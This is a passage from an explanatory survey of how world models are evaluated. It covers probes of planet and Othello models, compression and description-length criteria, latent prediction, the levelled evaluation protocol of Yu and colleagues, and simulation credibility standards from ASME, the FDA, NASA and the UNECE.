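The first measures whether the model respects the state. On the shelf, a copy that has learned the label for "right" should give the same label to "right, right, left". The second measures whether the model distinguishes between states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. When the state is continuous, as with planets, the tester compares the copies' predictions with those of an oracle, a learner that is given the true state.

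### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues trained a transformer with 109 million parameters on 10 million simulated solar systems, or 20 billion tokens (the symbols in its sequences). Each sequence gave the coordinates of a sun and up to ten planets at regular intervals. The model predicted positions in new solar systems with an $R^2$ above 0.9999, meaning that its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation.

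In Newton's mechanics, the state consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities. The answers to the 100 invented tasks were simple functions of this state. The fine-tuned copies did badly on the tasks, often making similar predictions for very different states and different predictions for very similar ones.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet. They gave it 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor. Next they fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in a larger set of simulated systems. They summarised its predictions with symbolic regression, a search for the formula that best fits a set of numbers. The correct formula is $F \propto m_1 m_2 / r^2$, where $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the two masses and $r$ is the distance between them. They got a different answer from each of five samples:

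| Sample | Formula for the predicted force |
|---|---|
| 1 | $\left(\sin\left(\frac{1}{\sin(r - 0.24)}\right) + 1.45\right) \cdot \frac{1}{1/r + m_2}$ |
| 2 | $\cos(\cos(2.19\, m_1))$ |
| 3 | $\cos(\sin(0.48 / m_1))$ |
| 4 | $\sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m_1)$ |
| 5 | $\cos(\cos(e^{m_2}))$ |

Three of the five leave out the distance. A simple method given the true state recovered Newton's law from every sample, so the examples contained enough information to find it.

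The table is evidence that the model's predictions don't follow any single law. We can't conclude from it that the model contains five laws, because symbolic regression always returns a formula, even for noise.

A model that fails to apply a law may also still have learned it. In a small side experiment, Vafa and colleagues gave three language models from 2025, including OpenAI's o3, the path of a planet and ten values of the force, without telling them that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions were poor. Newton's law had surely appeared many times in their training text, but they did not apply it to the unlabelled numbers.

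### Enough of an Othello board

The Othello experiments suggest that a model may learn just enough of the state to work out the legal moves, rather than the full state. Vafa and colleagues trained five kinds of network on Othello games, and the next move each network ranked highest was legal at least 99% of the time. They then fine-tuned one of the networks to output the board itself. The predicted boards often had discs of the wrong colour, but their legal moves frequently matched those on the true boards.

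The probe results support this. The transformer's distinction score was 0.46 for pairs of different boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different legal moves, so it was more likely to lump boards together when they allowed the same moves. This is like lumping together spots 2 and 3 on the shelf. It doesn't cause errors in predicting the next legal move, but the two boards will usually allow different moves later.

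The probe's scores don't capture everything useful that a model has learned. A transformer that had never seen a game of Othello scored 0.84 on distinction, compared with 0.62 for a trained one, and the two scored equally on respecting the state. Yet the trained one was much better at learning a new task, judging which colour had more discs on the board, with 95.6% accuracy compared with 75.4% for the untrained one. Across all their networks, Vafa and colleagues found that those with better probe scores tended to learn such tasks better, but the correlation ranged from 0.46 to 0.97 depending on the task and the measure.

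### Kepler or Newton

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) investigated why the planet model had failed and found a fault in how it received positions. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own token. At the start of training, nothing in the tokens indicates which bins are close together, so the model has to learn this from the data. It had only partly done so. When Liu and colleagues used a linear probe to read the coordinates from the trained model's tokens, they got an $R^2$ of about 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A model that represents positions this poorly can't compute distances reliably, let alone a force that depends on the square of the distance.

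One fix is to use fewer bins. In Liu and colleagues' small-scale tests, a model with twice as many bins needed about 2.2 times as much data to learn an equally good map. The other fix is to use continuous coordinates, but then small errors build up over a rollout until the planet falls into the sun or flies away. Vafa and colleagues had tried continuous coordinates and found that tokens worked better. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the model to correct small errors. With the right amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than tokens for every amount of training data.

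These repairs produced a model that fits ellipses. To get forces, Liu and colleagues also had to shorten the context, the number of past positions the model can see. The table shows how well a linear probe could read each kind of quantity from the model, as an $R^2$:

| Past positions in view | Force | Shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

Newton's mechanics suggests why. Over a short time step $\Delta t$, a planet of mass $m$ moves approximately according to

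$$\vec{r}_{t+1} \approx 2\vec{r}_t - \vec{r}_{t-1} + (\Delta t)^2\, \frac{\vec{F}_t}{m}.$$

The first two terms continue the planet's motion in a straight line, and the last bends its path towards the sun. A model given only two positions has too few points to fit an ellipse, so it has to compute the bend, which is effectively the force. With 100 positions, a model can fit an ellipse and extend it. Its predictions are also more accurate, because fitting a curve to many points is less sensitive to noise.

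The repair may not work unchanged in the original experiment. In Liu and colleagues' data, every sun pulls equally hard. Two positions give a planet's location and velocity but not the mass of its sun, so a model would need at least a third position to handle the varied suns in Vafa and colleagues' data. Liu and colleagues could read forces from the short-context model with linear probes, but they did not run the inductive bias probe on their repaired models, and nobody has shown that the short-context model learns new physics tasks faster.

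Readable forces don't guarantee good rollouts either. Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, found that a model's estimates of physical quantities could improve without its long predictions becoming more reliable. In their pendulum experiments, generating each step from learned equations of motion cut the average error in the angle over 400 steps from 0.88 to 0.22 radians.

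### Whether the probe erased the physics

Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, blame the test more than the model. They repeated the orbit experiment, leaving the model unchanged and reading the force from it with a linear probe, and the result had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force. After full fine-tuning, as in the inductive bias probe, the correlation was 0.05. All the suns in the fine-tuning data had the same mass, and training on such narrow data weakened the model's encoding of speed and distance.

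Internò and colleagues also found the opposite error. In simulations of supernovae, where the original models predicted poorly, a linear probe recovered almost no information about the energy, but fine-tuning produced a correlation of 0.71. The network had learned the task during the test. Fine-tuning can therefore destroy what a model had already learned or teach it something new.

Their result doesn't show that the planet model is Newtonian, since the forces read from it were still wrong by about 25% on average. Developers often fine-tune a model for a new task, and if this erases what the model had encoded about forces, their users get the poor predictions that Vafa and colleagues reported. The planet model most likely held rough information about forces and lost much of it when it was trained on a few narrow examples.

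### Different descriptions of the same orbit

Liu and colleagues' two kinds of model are one that fits ellipses and one that computes forces. Accuracy on the training task can't distinguish them, or would favour the one that fits ellipses. A new task could distinguish them, such as predicting the path of an orbiting spacecraft that switches on a weak engine and leaves it running. The path is no longer an ellipse, so the first model will go wrong, while the second can in principle be adapted by adding one more force. The ellipse is still the better choice for somebody who only wants to know where an asteroid will be next month.

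A model may also have found a different description of the state that is just as good. If the sun's mass is known, the ellipse, the planet's place on it and its direction of travel determine the planet's position and velocity, and vice versa. Kepler's description and Newton's then contain the same information. The compression and distinction tests can't penalise a model for using either, because they depend only on which histories lead to the same state. The same is true of the inductive bias probe when the number of states is finite.

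The version of the probe used for planets is less neutral, because its invented tasks were linear functions of Newton's quantities. A function that is simple in terms of velocities can be complicated in terms of ellipses, so a low score could mean that the model organises the same information differently. The force experiment is harder to explain this way, because the strength of the force depends only on the masses and the distance, and the distance follows directly from the coordinates that the model predicts so well.

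### When nobody knows the right state

Vafa and colleagues acknowledge the more practical limitation that the tester has to specify the right state in advance. A tester can do this for Manhattan with a street map and for Othello with the board, but nobody has a complete list of the possible states of a kitchen.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, show how far a tester can get without one. They study world models that turn observations into a latent code $z$ and predict how an action $a$ changes it. They call such a model faithful if it meets two conditions:

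$$\hat{f}(z_t, a_t) = z_{t+1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad z_t = z'_{t'} \;\Rightarrow\; s_t = s'_{t'}.$$

The first condition requires the predicted code to match the code of the observation that actually follows. The second requires that two histories get the same code only if they lead to the same state $s$, which is the idea behind sequence distinction. Anyone with recordings of actions and observations can check the first condition. But a model that gave every observation the same code would pass that check perfectly, and ruling out such a model requires some knowledge of the true state.

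Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider also tested DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two agents that learn from reward with the help of a latent world model. Both earned high rewards on simple control tasks even when their predicted codes were inaccurate after a few steps. The researchers then removed the parts of TD-MPC2 that estimate rewards and choose actions, and planned with its predictions alone. For the versions that learned from images, the reward fell sharply on two of the three tasks, so the removed parts had been compensating for a poor world model. For a version of TD-MPC2 that received the true state as input, reward did not correlate significantly with the accuracy of the predicted codes across 30 tasks.

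The compression test may be the easiest to apply outside games and simulations, because the tester only needs to know that two histories end in the same state, not what that state consists of. A laboratory could move a cup to the same spot with two different series of pushes and compare the model's predictions from there. But if one series cracked the cup, the states would differ, and a model that predicted the same future for both would be wrong.

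## Whether a shorter description is a better model

The tests in the previous section need a tester who knows the right state, or at least knows when two histories end in the same state. Description length needs only the data. It is the number of bits it takes to write the data down exactly using a world model, including the bits for the model itself. A model that captures a regularity encodes it once instead of repeating it for every episode, so the total is small.

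### Prediction and compression

If a model gives an outcome probability $p$, a coding program can store that outcome in about $-\log_2 p$ bits. Expected outcomes get short codes and surprising ones get long codes. If a model predicts that a push will succeed with probability 0.9, for instance, a success takes 0.15 bits and a failure 3.32. (Fractions of a bit make sense as averages over a long sequence.)

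Cueva (2026), in *Theory as Data Compression*, sets out what happens when the model is wrong. If outcomes follow the distribution $P$ and the model predicts $Q$, the average length is

$$\mathbb{E}_P[-\log_2 Q] = H(P) + D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q).$$

The entropy $H(P)$ is the average code length with a perfect model, and it is above zero because the outcomes are partly random. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra length caused by the model's errors, and is zero only if $Q$ equals $P$. Predicting probabilities accurately and compressing well are therefore the same task.

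For the cup, the average number of bits per push is:

| Pushes in the log | Perfect model | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gentle only | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.52 |
| Hard only | 0.72 | 2.69 | 0.76 |
| Half gentle, half hard | 0.60 | 1.58 | 0.64 |

Model A gives the shorter description of the log of gentle pushes, and its lead grows with more of them, reaching about 53 bits after 1,000. Model B gives a much shorter description of the mixed log, and it would lead even if only one push in 30 were hard. So compression is a reliable way to compare models only to the extent that the data cover the range of actions.

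### Counting the model

These figures exclude the model's own length, so they measure predictive accuracy in different units. By this count, no model could beat a table that listed every push in the log with its result, because the table would need no further bits for the results. Adding the model's length to the count removes the table's unfair advantage.

The theoretical ideal is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs a string $x$ and then halts:

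$$K(x) = \min\{|p| : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $U$ is a general-purpose computer and $|p|$ is the length of program $p$ in bits. A string of a million alternating zeros and ones has a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than the record itself. Changing the programming language changes $K$ by at most a constant that doesn't depend on $x$. But no program can compute $K$ for every string, because that would require determining which programs eventually halt.

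Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964 that a learner should favour hypotheses with short programs. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (2025) gives the idea its strongest form, that the best scientific model of some observations is the shortest program that generates them. Jorma Rissanen turned this into a practical rule in 1978, the minimum description length principle. It selects the model $M$ that minimises

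$$L(M) + L(D \mid M),$$

the bits for the model plus the bits for the data $D$ given the model. This is a two-part code. As *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (2026) explains, it amounts to choosing the most probable model in Bayesian terms, with shorter models more probable beforehand.

Suppose one model of the cup uses a single success rate for all pushes and another uses separate rates for gentle and hard ones. Stating a rate to the nearest hundredth takes about 7 bits. For a typical log of 10 pushes, half of them hard, the single-rate model gives the shorter total description, at 17 bits against 20. With 100 pushes, the two-rate model gives the shorter one, at 74 bits against 106, because the second rate now saves more bits in describing the outcomes than it takes to state.

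Jürgen Schmidhuber, co-author of the 2018 *World Models* paper, proposed penalising programs for their running time as well as their length. Marcus Hutter built a theory of an ideal agent on Solomonoff's work and funds a prize for compressing a fixed extract of Wikipedia. Compression is an appealing test because nobody has to name a task, a reward or a list of features. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) explains that any regularity that helps prediction also helps compression, and vice versa. In the standard example from science, Kepler's laws shortened the record of planetary positions, and Newton's law shortened it further while covering new phenomena. The transformer trained on simulated orbits predicted positions almost perfectly, so a compression test would favour Newton's law over it mainly because the law has a shorter description.

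Penalizing a model's flexibility works well when that flexibility can be calculated. Cueva simulated 10,000 datasets from each of two economic theories of risky choice. Both theories have two parameters, but one can fit more patterns than the other. When the less flexible theory had generated the data, criteria that count parameters selected it 48% of the time, testing on held-out data 68%, and minimum description length 99%.

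A preference for simplicity can also mislead. In the locked-drawer example, models of both worlds encode the logged results equally well, so we would choose the shorter one. That is probably the model in which a hard pull opens any drawer, since it has no hidden lock to describe, but it may be false.

### The cost of a large network

There is no agreed way to count the bits in a large neural network. Counting the bits needed to write out every weight gives too high a figure, because many networks still work after heavy compression. Any lower count requires choosing which weights get short codes, and Shaw and colleagues stress that this choice determines which networks look simple. They proved that transformers have counting schemes that approach the best possible compression of any dataset, up to a constant, as the networks grow. They also built by hand a network that was simple by one such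 count and generalised well on a small algorithmic task, but standard training from a random start never produced a network like it.

Prequential coding avoids the problem. The sender encodes the first outcome using an untrained model, trains the model on that outcome, encodes the next one, and so on:

$$L_{\text{preq}} = \sum_{i} -\log_2 Q_{\theta_{i-1}}(y_i)$$

Here $\theta_{i-1}$ stands for the weights after training on the first $i-1$ outcomes. The receiver repeats the same training on the decoded outcomes and gets the same network, so the sender never transmits the weights. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) recommends the method for networks because their number of parameters is a poor measure of their complexity.

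The regret is the difference between this length and the length under the fully trained model. It is roughly the number of extra bits needed because the model is still learning. For example, a simple learner might predict success with probability $(s+1)/(n+2)$ after $s$ successes in $n$ pushes. For ten gentle pushes with nine successes, it needs 6.8 bits, while a model that used 0.9 from the start would need 4.7, so the regret is 2.1 bits. For 100 pushes with 90 successes, the regret is only 3.7 bits.

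*Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested whether regret predicts the generalisation gap, which is how much worse a network does on new examples than on its training examples. Across 540 image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, regret and the gap had a correlation of 0.92. The only other measure based purely on the complexity of the weights had a correlation of 0.25 when the gap was measured in loss, and 0.08 when it was measured in errors. Results for 99 classifiers on the harder CIFAR-100 were similar.

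They also proved that expected regret is at least the description length of the trained weights, given two conditions. The network must fit its training labels almost perfectly, and its weights must not determine those labels almost uniquely, as they would if it had memorised them. Three CIFAR-100 networks that had hardly learned anything failed the first condition and had negative regret.

They use this to derive a bound on errors in a fixed, finite test set, but the bound is too loose to guarantee anything. It includes the length of the description needed to specify which examples went into the training set, and that term alone is so large that a network could get every test example wrong and still satisfy the bound. The evidence is therefore the correlation, which comes from image classifiers, not world models. The test photographs also resembled the training photographs. Model A would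 likewise show a small gap between training and test performance if a log of gentle pushes were split at random into training and test sets.

### Theories as short programs

*Learning to Theorize the World from Observation* (Baek, Lee and colleagues, 2026) builds a preference for short descriptions into a world model. Its system, NEO, takes pairs of observations from before and after a change and explains each pair with a program made of learned steps. For each possible program length $k$, it computes the prediction error $\ell_k$, then picks the length that minimises $\lambda^k \ell_k$. A $\lambda$ above 1 penalises longer programs.

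In one test, an object moves around a grid in hidden sequences of one to three moves, and the training data contain only a third of the possible sequences. The system must infer a program from one before-and-after pair and apply it to an object that starts somewhere else. NEO was correct on 93.3% of new sequences and 84.5% of sequences longer than any in training. A rival system that represented each whole change with a single code scored 98.3% on familiar sequences and zero on new ones.

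Baek and colleagues partly credit the minimum description length principle, but their own checks suggest that the reusable steps mattered more. In a version of NEO with room for 36 different steps, raising $\lambda$ to 1.2 cut success on new sequences from 97.6% to 16.0%, because the system began to treat whole sequences as single steps. It recovered programs of the right length only at $\lambda = 1.0$, where the formula has no length penalty, and at 0.8, where the formula favours longer programs. The formula also counts only the steps in each program, not the network that carries them out, so programs can look short because complexity has moved into the steps. All the tests used small artificial worlds without randomness.

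### Noise and structure

Random noise takes many bits to store, but a model can learn nothing from it. A video of television static would have a very long description under any model. The total number of bits therefore doesn't show how much of the description a model could have learned from.

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, try to separate the two parts for an observer with limited computing power. Among all the programs $P$ that can run within a time limit $T$, they take the one with the shortest two-part code for the data $X$:

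$$P^\star = \arg\min_{P \in \mathcal{P}_T} \Big\{ |P| + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big] \Big\}$$

The length of this program, $|P^\star|$, is the data's epiplexity, the amount of structure that such an observer can extract. The number of additional bits needed to encode the data with the program is the time-bounded entropy. These bits look random to this observer even if they aren't.

Rows of black and white cells, in which a fixed rule updates each cell according to its own colour and its neighbours', illustrate this. All the rules are about equally short, but a network trained to predict the outcome many updates later learned very different amounts depending on the rule. Rule 15 produces a simple pattern, low in both entropy and epiplexity. Rule 30 produces what looks like pure noise, with high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produces moving shapes that collide in regular ways,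 and its epiplexity is high.

A network with enough computing power can just run rule 54 step by step. In a further experiment, epiplexity rose with computing power as networks learned more about the shapes, then dropped suddenly once they had enough to run the rule itself. The shortest description of a world may therefore be useless to an agent that can't run it in time. For example, a robot planning how to push a cup is better off with a longer list of facts about cups than with the laws governing their atoms.

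For real data, Finzi and colleagues estimate that over 99% of the information in a large set of small images is random to the networks they used. Text had the most epiplexity, followed by records of chess games. Video had less than still images of the same resolution, probably because successive frames repeat each other. These figures are rough because the easier of their two methods, which takes the area under a network's training-loss curve above its final value, usually gives estimates several times larger than the more rigorous method. The two methods mostly agree on rankings. *Compositional Objectives* (2026) adds that both require too much computation to use directly as a training signal.

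Finzi and colleagues intend epiplexity for choosing data, not models, so it doesn't show whether Model A or Model B is better. It could help a developer decide which robot recordings to train on, but high epiplexity means only that a model can learn a lot from them, and what it learns may be irrelevant to the robot's job. In their chess experiment, putting the final board before the moves made the games harder to predict but raised epiplexity. Networks trained this way later judged who was winning more accurately and solved chess puzzles about equally well.

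### The case for latent prediction

In video, most bits describe details that don't matter for any decision. *Should we predict pixels for world models in robotics?* (animajumdar, 2026) gives the examples of leaves moving in the background and the exact face of the next person to walk through a door. Yann LeCun has argued for years that a model should predict a latent code that leaves out such details, rather than pixels. The argument is strongest over long periods, since predicting every pixel an hour ahead seems both hopeless and unnecessary.

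Testers can't compare latent models by how many bits each needs for its own codes, because a code that never changes takes zero bits. For the same reason, developers have to add something to training that keeps the code informative. The essay also points out that video has practical advantages, because vision-language models can check it and policies that take camera images can act in it. Its author expects video models to dominate robotics for two or three years and latent prediction to become essential within about five years.

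Scardecchia and Yang (2026), in *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents*, show the trade-off in a toy world. Each observation contains two numbers that respond to actions and 100 that are pure noise. A network trained to reconstruct observations gave the noise as much weight as the signal, so it captured the signal reliably only when its code was nearly as large as the observation. A network trained only to make its codes predictable kept the signal and lost nearly all the noise. With a code of 100 numbers, a network trained on both goals reconstructed observations nearly as well as the first network, and its errors in predicting the next code were almost 50 times smaller.

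The combination also helped on real robot video. Among models whose codes allowed equally good reconstruction, the added goal cut pixel error by 3% on familiar robot setups and by 14% on unfamiliar ones, but the network that produces the codes needed about 35 times as many training updates. Scardecchia and Yang then let the decoder see an earlier frame, so that the code only had to carry what had changed. They used the resulting world models to evaluate three robot policies. With ten sampling steps per prediction, the evaluations had a correlation of 0.62 with real success rates, against 0.51 for a standard model, but the difference was within the margin of error. With two steps, the difference was clear, at 0.67 against 0.21.

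Latent training can also leave out information that decisions need. A recurring fault in the models that Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider trained on images was inaccurate velocity, which a controller needs but a single frame doesn't show. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* recommends judging latent models by whether their rollouts preserve what planning needs, so the test again depends on the task.

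### Compressing for a task

Information theory has a precise version of leaving things out. If $d$ measures how bad it is to replace $x$ by an approximation $\hat{x}$, and a user will tolerate an average badness of $D$, the smallest number of bits per observation is

$$R(D) = \min_{p(\hat{x} \mid x)\,:\; \mathbb{E}[d(x,\hat{x})] \le D} I(X; \hat{X}),$$

where $I$ is the information that the approximation carries about the original. Everything depends on $d$. If it compares pixels, the leaves matter, and if it compares the decisions a robot would make, they don't.

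*On Task Scope and Information Retention in Source Coding* (2026) shows that adding a task can raise the minimum number of bits a description needs. On the shelf with five spots, where the cup is equally likely to be on each, a robot that only needs to know whether it may push the cup left needs 0.72 bits on average. If it also needs to know whether it may push right, it needs 1.37 bits, and knowing the exact spot takes 2.32. A code designed only for the first task would not be enough for the second, and further training on the codes could not recover the missing information.

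Some designers of AI agents already use this approach to decide what an agent should remember. In *MemoWM* (2026), an agent can drop any detail of the past that a world model would fill in correctly. The agent weighs the chance of a wrong guess, and the harm it would do to the agent's answer, against the bits needed to store the correct detail. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) studies when an agent can safely merge two histories because the difference wouldn't affect its decisions. Value equivalence applies the same principle to the world model itself by ignoring errors that don't change a policy's value.

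Compressing everything doesn't require choosing a task, but some of the bits go to describing noise. Compressing for a task avoids this but works only for the tasks somebody thought of. The two methods can also rank models differently. Suppose a Model C predicts success rates of 0.6 for gentle pushes and 0.1 for hard ones. It needs 0.79 bits per push on the mixed log, while Model B needs 0.64, so Model B compresses better. But if the reward for a successful hard push is 3, Model B leads to choosing the hard push, when the gentle push that Model C leads to is correct. If the reward is 5, the models lead to the same choices as before, but the hard push is now correct. A model with the shortest possible code on the mixed log would have both success rates exactly right, so it would lead to the correct choice at every reward.

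## Setting standards for generative simulators

Developers who release a generative simulator have to decide which of these tests to run, and customers have to decide which results to require. Yu and colleagues propose a procedure for models meant to guide robots and other agents. It starts by ranking tests in eight levels, according to how directly they bear on decisions.

| Level | Question | Example of evidence |
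|---|---|---|
| L0 | Does the video look real? | Viewers' preferences |
| L1 | Does it match recordings the model hasn't seen? | Image error on held-out episodes |
| L2 | Does it show the requested task and objects? | A judge's score for following instructions |
| L3 | Does it look physically possible? | Checks that objects don't vanish or overlap |
| L4 | Do different actions have the right different effects? | Two actions from the same starting point |
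| L5 | Does the model predict success and reward correctly? | Error in predicted return |
| L6 | Does it put policies in the right order? | Pairwise ranking accuracy |
| L7 | Do real decisions improve? | Policy lift |

A latent model that can't generate images fails L0 but may succeed at L7, while a video generator can do well at L0 to L3 even if it ignores its action input. Yu and colleagues therefore use L0 to L3 to diagnose faults. They treat L4 as the first real test of a model meant for decisions, and L5 to L7 as the most direct evidence.

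They also sorted published work by level, which shows where results are missing. *WoVR* reports results at L1 and L7, which show that the images are accurate and the final policy succeeded, but not whether the model correctly predicts the effects of actions. *WorldGym* reports results at L4 and L6 but not L7, so they don't show how a policy trained inside the model would perform.

### The contract, the gates and the card

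Before testing starts, the developer declares a contract that specifies the tasks, the kinds of policy, the form of the actions, the length of the rollouts and the intended use, such as ranking policies or training them. The developer therefore has to state in writing the purpose for which the simulator should be adequate.

The testers then choose four sets of policies: the ones that produced the training data, a fixed set ranging from weak to strong, some that lead into unfamiliar situations, and some that an optimiser found inside the model. They need the optimised policies to measure the exploitability gap. Afterwards the developer publishes a card that answers twelve questions, such as how long the tested rollouts were and whether anybody tried to exploit the model. The developer may answer "none" to the question about counterfactual data, but has to write it down.

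Yu and colleagues would rather see all eight scores than a single number. For leaderboards that need one number, they suggest

$$S = G_4\, G_5\, G_6 \sum_{k=4}^{7} w_k S_k,$$

where $S_k$ is the score at level $k$ and $w_k$ is its weight. Each gate $G$ is 1 if the model passes at that level and 0 if it fails, so one failure reduces the whole score to zero. The scores for L0 to L3 don't appear, which means that good pictures can't make up for a failed action test.

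In the cup example, suppose Model A's sharp video averages 0.95 on the four lowest levels and Model B's blurry video averages 0.25. The other scores follow from figures in earlier examples.

| Level | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| L0 to L3 (average) | 0.95 | 0.25 |
| L4 (1 minus the interventional prediction error) | 0.65 | 0.90 |
| L5 (1 minus the average error in predicted return) | 0.58 | 0.89 |
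| L6 (pairwise ranking accuracy) | 0 | 1 |
| L7 (share of the best possible lift over a coin-tossing robot) | 0 | 1 |
| Plain average of all eight levels | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Gated score with equal weights | 0 | 0.95 |

A leaderboard based on the plain average would rank Model A first, even though a robot that plans with it chooses the wrong push. Model A fails the gate at L4 because it predicts no difference between the pushes, and it fails at L6 because it puts them in the wrong order.

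Yu and colleagues don't give pass marks, and these can matter more than the weights. If the largest permitted error at L5 were 0.10, Model B's error of 0.11 would reduce its score from 0.95 to zero. The contract can supply a less arbitrary mark. Two pushes will come out in the right order if the model's error on each is less than half the difference between their true values. This gives a different mark for the customer in a hurry, who pays 3 for a successful hard push:

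| | Hard push earns 1.2 | Hard push earns 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True values (gentle, hard) | 0.90, 0.24 | 0.90, 0.60 |
| Error must stay below | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| Model A's largest error | 0.84 | 2.10 |
| Model B's largest error | 0.12 | 0.30 |

Model B passes for the ordinary customer but fails for the one in a hurry, and it does recommend the wrong push to that customer. The rule is stricter than necessary, since a model that overstated every value by the same amount would fail it but still choose correctly. The rule also requires a rough idea of the true values before testing. Model A's developer could honestly declare a contract for gentle pushes only, because the model predicts those exactly. Customers would then know not to use it for anything else.

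### The cost of testing everything

An obvious objection is that all this would take too long on real robots, especially since developers build world models largely to avoid such trials. Suppose testers choose five policies of each of the four kinds and try each policy 50 times on each of ten tasks. That makes 10,000 attempts. At two minutes each, one robot would have to run continuously for about two weeks to test one version of one model.

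Yu and colleagues accept the objection and describe their protocol as modular and aspirational. They also accept that easily computed video scores may predict success in some fields, and that testers can use them there if so. But the protocol doesn't establish how much testing is enough for a given model. Engineers who rely on conventional simulations have worked on that question for decades, and they usually demand more evidence when more depends on the model.

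### How V&V 40 sets the evidence required

The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published the best-developed version of this answer as *Assessing Credibility of Computational Modeling through Verification and Validation* (2018), a standard for medical devices that engineers call V&V 40. Viceconti, Pappalardo and colleagues (2021), in *In silico trials*, explain its steps. An invented robot that serves tea in a care home can illustrate them:

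1. State the question of interest. Here it is whether a new policy spills tea less often than the old one.
2. Define the context of use, meaning what the model will contribute to the answer and what other evidence there will be. For instance, the model might rank ten new policies, after which the best one serves 200 cups on a real robot.
3. Rate the model's influence on the decision. It is modest if the real trials follow, and high if the company releases the policy straight from the simulator.
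4. Rate the consequence of a wrong decision. Spilling cold water is a nuisance, but spilling hot tea could scald somebody.
5. Combine influence and consequence into a model risk, and use it to set goals for the evidence. The standard lists separate factors, such as the number of test samples, and grades the rigour of each.
6. Gather the evidence. Verification checks that the program solves its equations correctly, and validation compares its output with experiments.
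7. Assess applicability, which is how close those experiments come to the intended use, and decide whether the evidence is sufficient.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) borrowed the first steps for AI models in a draft guidance on drugs, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025). In one example, a drug can cause a life-threatening reaction, and a model alone determines which trial participants may go home after a dose. Influence and consequence are both high, so the model risk is high. In another, a model checks photographs of vials to see whether each contains the right amount of a drug. A mistake could also harm patients, but the factory measures a sample from every batch, so the model's influence is low and its risk is medium. The sampling reduces the evidence required for the model without changing the model.

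Setting standards still takes a lot of judgment, as a recent case shows. Park and Lee (2026), in *Risk-informed credibility goals for finite element simulation of rib bone plates*, used one simulation of titanium plates for broken ribs in two ways. It was the only evidence that adding screw holes would not weaken a plate, and it supplemented bench tests of plates with new shapes. An error would have had medium consequences in both uses, but the model's influence was high in the first and medium in the second. They gathered evidence to the stricter standard for both and set the acceptable error according to the risk, with a limit of 10% for the second use.

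The simulation agreed with bending tests to within 5%, and it predicted that extra holes would change a plate's performance by less than 0.2%. But nobody bent a plate with the extra holes to check that prediction. Park and Lee also aimed for the lowest grade on the number and range of test conditions, because they tested only one condition. The procedure requires a grade for every factor, so a reader can easily find both gaps. The engineers and the regulator still have to decide whether to accept them.

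The 2018 edition of V&V 40 is still current. ASME (2026) listed it in March 2026 under the newer name VVUQ 40, and *An Example of Assessing Computational Model Credibility* (2026) adds a worked example about part of an artificial knee. But the standard covers physics-based models, as does the FDA's final guidance for devices, *Assessing the Credibility of Computational Modeling and Simulation in Medical Device Submissions* (2023), which explicitly excludes machine learning. The FDA's drug guidance covers AI, but the FDA's web page *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development*, which lists documents up to January 2026, still labels it a draft. A company that tested a surgical robot inside a video generator would therefore have no finished guidance written for its case by ASME or the FDA.

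### Spacecraft and cars

NASA's rules for simulations are partly a response to the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003. A piece of foam hit the shuttle's wing during launch, and engineers estimated the damage with a program called Crater, although the foam was several hundred times larger than the pieces in the tests behind the program. Crater predicted deep damage to the shuttle's tiles, but the engineers discounted this because the program had overestimated damage before. Columbia broke up on its return, killing all seven astronauts. In V&V 40's terms, the program's applicability was poor, since its past errors on small pieces were little help in interpreting its prediction for a large one.

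The current edition of NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations*, NASA-STD-7009B, dates from March 2024. According to Validas' *What Is NASA-STD-7009B?*, it has 43 requirements and grades evidence from 0, for insufficient, to 4. A model reaches level 4 in validation only if all its outputs compare well with data from the real system across that system's full operation. The original edition put documentation first. According to NASA's software handbook, engineers had to record whatever they did to check a model and state clearly if they had done nothing. The handbook that accompanies the standard now includes advice on applying it to AI models (NASA, 2026).

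The newest rules, which a UN forum adopted on 24 June 2026, cover driverless vehicles. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) describes them as the first international regulation for such vehicles. A manufacturer must present a safety case, a structured argument that its system poses no unreasonable risk. UN News (2026) reports that virtual testing tools must meet strict credibility criteria. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a service that tracks vehicle rules, lists the regulation as number 185. New UN vehicle regulations normally take effect at least six months after the vote, which would mean early 2027.

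European Union rules from 2022 contain such criteria. They cover what a simulation can do, how accurately it reproduces measured data, whether its data and algorithms are sound, how much training its users need, and whether it suits the vehicle and roads being simulated. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) records a proposal, dated two weeks before the UN vote, that manufacturers document the scope and limitations of every simulation toolchain. Such documentation would be close to the contract that Yu and colleagues want.

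### Applying the older rules to video generators

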